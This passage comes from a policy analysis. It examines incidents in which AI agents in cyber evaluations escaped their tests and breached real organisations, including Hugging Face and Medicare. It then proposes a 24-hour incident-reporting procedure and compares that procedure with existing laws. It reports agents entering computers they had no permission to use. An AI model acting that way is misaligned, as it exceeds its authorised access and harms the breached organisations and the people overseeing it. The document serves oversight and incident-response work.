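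Even if the attack had qualified, the law would not have sped up the warning. The 15-day deadline, counted from 20 July, would have fallen on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI had gone public. A duty to report any agent that reaches the internet without permission could have mattered more, because the reporting period would have started in late May. An official might plausibly then have asked OpenAI to stop the tests until it had fixed the problem, though this is far from certain. No official could have warned Hugging Face specifically, since nobody knew where the agents would go.

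The Frontier Model Forum could have passed OpenAI's early observations to other developers, but Hugging Face was not on its published list of members. A channel between governments had no obvious role, because both companies are headquartered in the United States, but it would have mattered if the victim had been Chinese. For the four days after 16 July, investigators could not have told Beijing whether they were dealing with criminals, a foreign government or a failed test.

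### Three organisations learn from Anthropic

Anthropic looked for similar failures in its own tests after reading about OpenAI's. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it gave these dates:

- April: the earliest of the incidents takes place, and neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner, Irregular, notices.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face attack.
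- 23 July: Anthropic starts a review, which eventually covers 141,006 test runs, and stops all its cyber evaluations the same day.
- 24 July: it has identified three cases in which a Claude model got into a real organisation's systems.
- 27 July: it notifies Irregular and tries to contact the three organisations.
- 30 July: it tells the public, while still trying to reach one of the three.

Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic notified them three days after it learned of the incidents, and two of those days were a weekend. But at least 85 days had passed between the earliest incident and its discovery.

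According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, none of these disclosures triggered California's law either, and Meta reported a similar breakout. A 15-day deadline would have changed nothing, since Anthropic made its disclosure well within that time.

OpenAI's public post was the most effective warning in this case, and led to a review by Anthropic within two days. If OpenAI had instead told other developers in late May that an agent had got out of a closed test, Anthropic could have begun its review up to eight weeks sooner. That assumes Anthropic would have reacted as strongly to a private note about a contained problem as it did to front-page news, which is doubtful.

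### Most of the delay came before discovery

| | Medicare | Hugging Face | Anthropic's earliest incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| From breach to the developer's discovery | 54 days | 9 days | 12 to 16 weeks |
| From discovery to telling the victim | 29 days | Same day | 3 days |
| Who noticed first | The developer | The victim | The developer |
| Counterfactual saving from a 15-day duty | 14 days | None | None |
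| Counterfactual saving from a 3-day duty | 26 days | None | None |

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have helped only in the Medicare case, where it would have removed less than a third of the delay. The larger problem was that developers did not know what their agents were doing, so a reporting duty needs to be paired with a duty to check for incidents.

On its own, a duty to report breaches could discourage companies from searching their records, because a company that found a breach would have to report it and might be sued. OpenAI did search, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the search went back to November 2025. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day on computing for the review.

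Watching agents as they work should take less work than searching old records, and it lets someone intervene. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company tested the system on an attack it already understood, so the next failure may be harder to spot.

### A reporting procedure

The procedure below tries to fix what went wrong in these cases. The deadlines are proposals and would need testing in exercises.

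1. **Trigger.** A developer reports whenever an AI system it runs enters, changes or takes data from a computer it had no permission to use, even if nobody has found any damage. It also reports an escape from a closed test that reaches nobody else, but only to its government. The clock starts when any employee or contractor has good reason to believe this has happened. Developers have to monitor risky tests while they run and keep the records.
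2. **First recipient.** The developer tells the owner of the affected computer and, at the same time, a desk at its national cyber security agency that someone staffs day and night. If the developer can't find or reach the owner, the agency takes over.
3. **Deadline.** A first notice goes out within 24 hours, a fuller one within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The EU's cyber security directive, NIS2, already sets these stages for important organisations that suffer an attack.
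4. **Minimum content.** The first notice states which system was involved and whether it has stopped, when it acted, whose computers it reached, what it read or changed as far as anyone knows, how to recognise its activity, and whom to call. The developer marks guesses as guesses.
5. **Onward notice.** The agency informs a contact point in every affected country within another 24 hours. The contact point acknowledges the message and tells its own AI institute. If the developer hears no confirmation, it contacts the foreign government itself.
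6. **Confidentiality.** Only people who have to repair something get the technical details. The agency publishes a short summary, naming the developer, after the repair or after 90 days, whichever comes first. Other developers get a warning without the victim's name straight away, possibly through an industry body.
7. **Legal protection.** Nobody can use a prompt and honest report as evidence against the developer in court. Victims can still sue over the breach and prove it by other means. A developer that reports late loses the protection, and one that conceals an incident pays a fine.

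The legal protection covers the report, not the breach, so liability still gives developers a reason to be careful. Some protection is necessary because reporting a breach can expose a developer to legal action. Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI reported it, and was considering whether the breach had broken its laws.

Under this procedure, OpenAI's record of 12 August would have led to a notice to Services Australia by 13 August, and the Australian government's contact point would have been told by 14 August. Australia's senior officials actually found out on about 19 September, 36 days later. A notice on 14 August would still have come eight weeks after the breach, and only the monitoring duty could have brought it forward to June.

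The desk should accept reports from victims as well. By 16 July, Hugging Face had reported the attack on it to law enforcement, and OpenAI had investigated its own agents for breaking into an internal service. If both companies had reported to the same desk, someone might have matched the reports before 20 July.

A trigger this broad would produce more reports than the agency could handle if every business that uses an AI agent had to report each mistake. The agency could handle reports at the rate of OpenAI's notices, which went to more than 100 organisations over roughly eleven weeks, or fewer than two a day. The duty should begin with frontier developers, who run the most capable agents with the fewest safeguards.

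Kwon's original reason for waiting was that an early notice can be wrong, and an agency that receives many false alarms may stop reading them. The two-stage deadline handles this fairly well because the developer can withdraw or correct the first notice within three days.

### How this compares with existing duties

| | Proposed procedure | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
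| Trigger | Any unauthorised access, or an escape from a closed test | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic risk | Serious harm to people, property, rights or infrastructure, with serious cyber breaches named in the code |
| First recipient | The victim and a national agency | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 24 hours, then 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
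| Notice to countries outside | Within another 24 hours | No duty | No duty |
| Confidentiality | A public summary within 90 days | Exempt from the state's public records law | The AI Office has to protect confidential information |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require reports within 72 hours, and Illinois has passed a similar law. Both use California's term, "critical safety incident", so a shorter deadline may not help if the definition excludes most of the 2026 incidents.

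The EU code comes closer to the proposal. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cyber breach that involves their model. OpenAI signed the code, but it is uncertain whether this duty would have applied to the Hugging Face incident. An internal research model did most of the damage there, and the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If the duty had applied to the Medicare breach, the AI Office would have heard about it by 17 August but would not have had to tell the Australian government.

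California's law has the same gap. It lets officials pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to the text on CounselStack. That list omits foreign governments, so a warning for Australia would have to go through the federal government, which no rule requires to forward it. The public can also report an incident, according to the bill text of *SB 53*, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer to do so.

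Changing the trigger may now be politically easier. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting. In September, legislators from California, New York and Illinois called on the leading companies to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). A pact could produce common forms and faster warnings between developers, but those legislators are better placed to fix the definitions in their own laws.

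Governments can improve how they receive warnings without waiting for any of this. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours and then took another week to reach the officials responsible for AI and national cyber security. A country can publish one address for AI incidents, have staff monitor it at night and give developers a phone number. It can also tell its agencies to forward a developer's report the same day, even if they haven't yet confirmed that the weakness is real.
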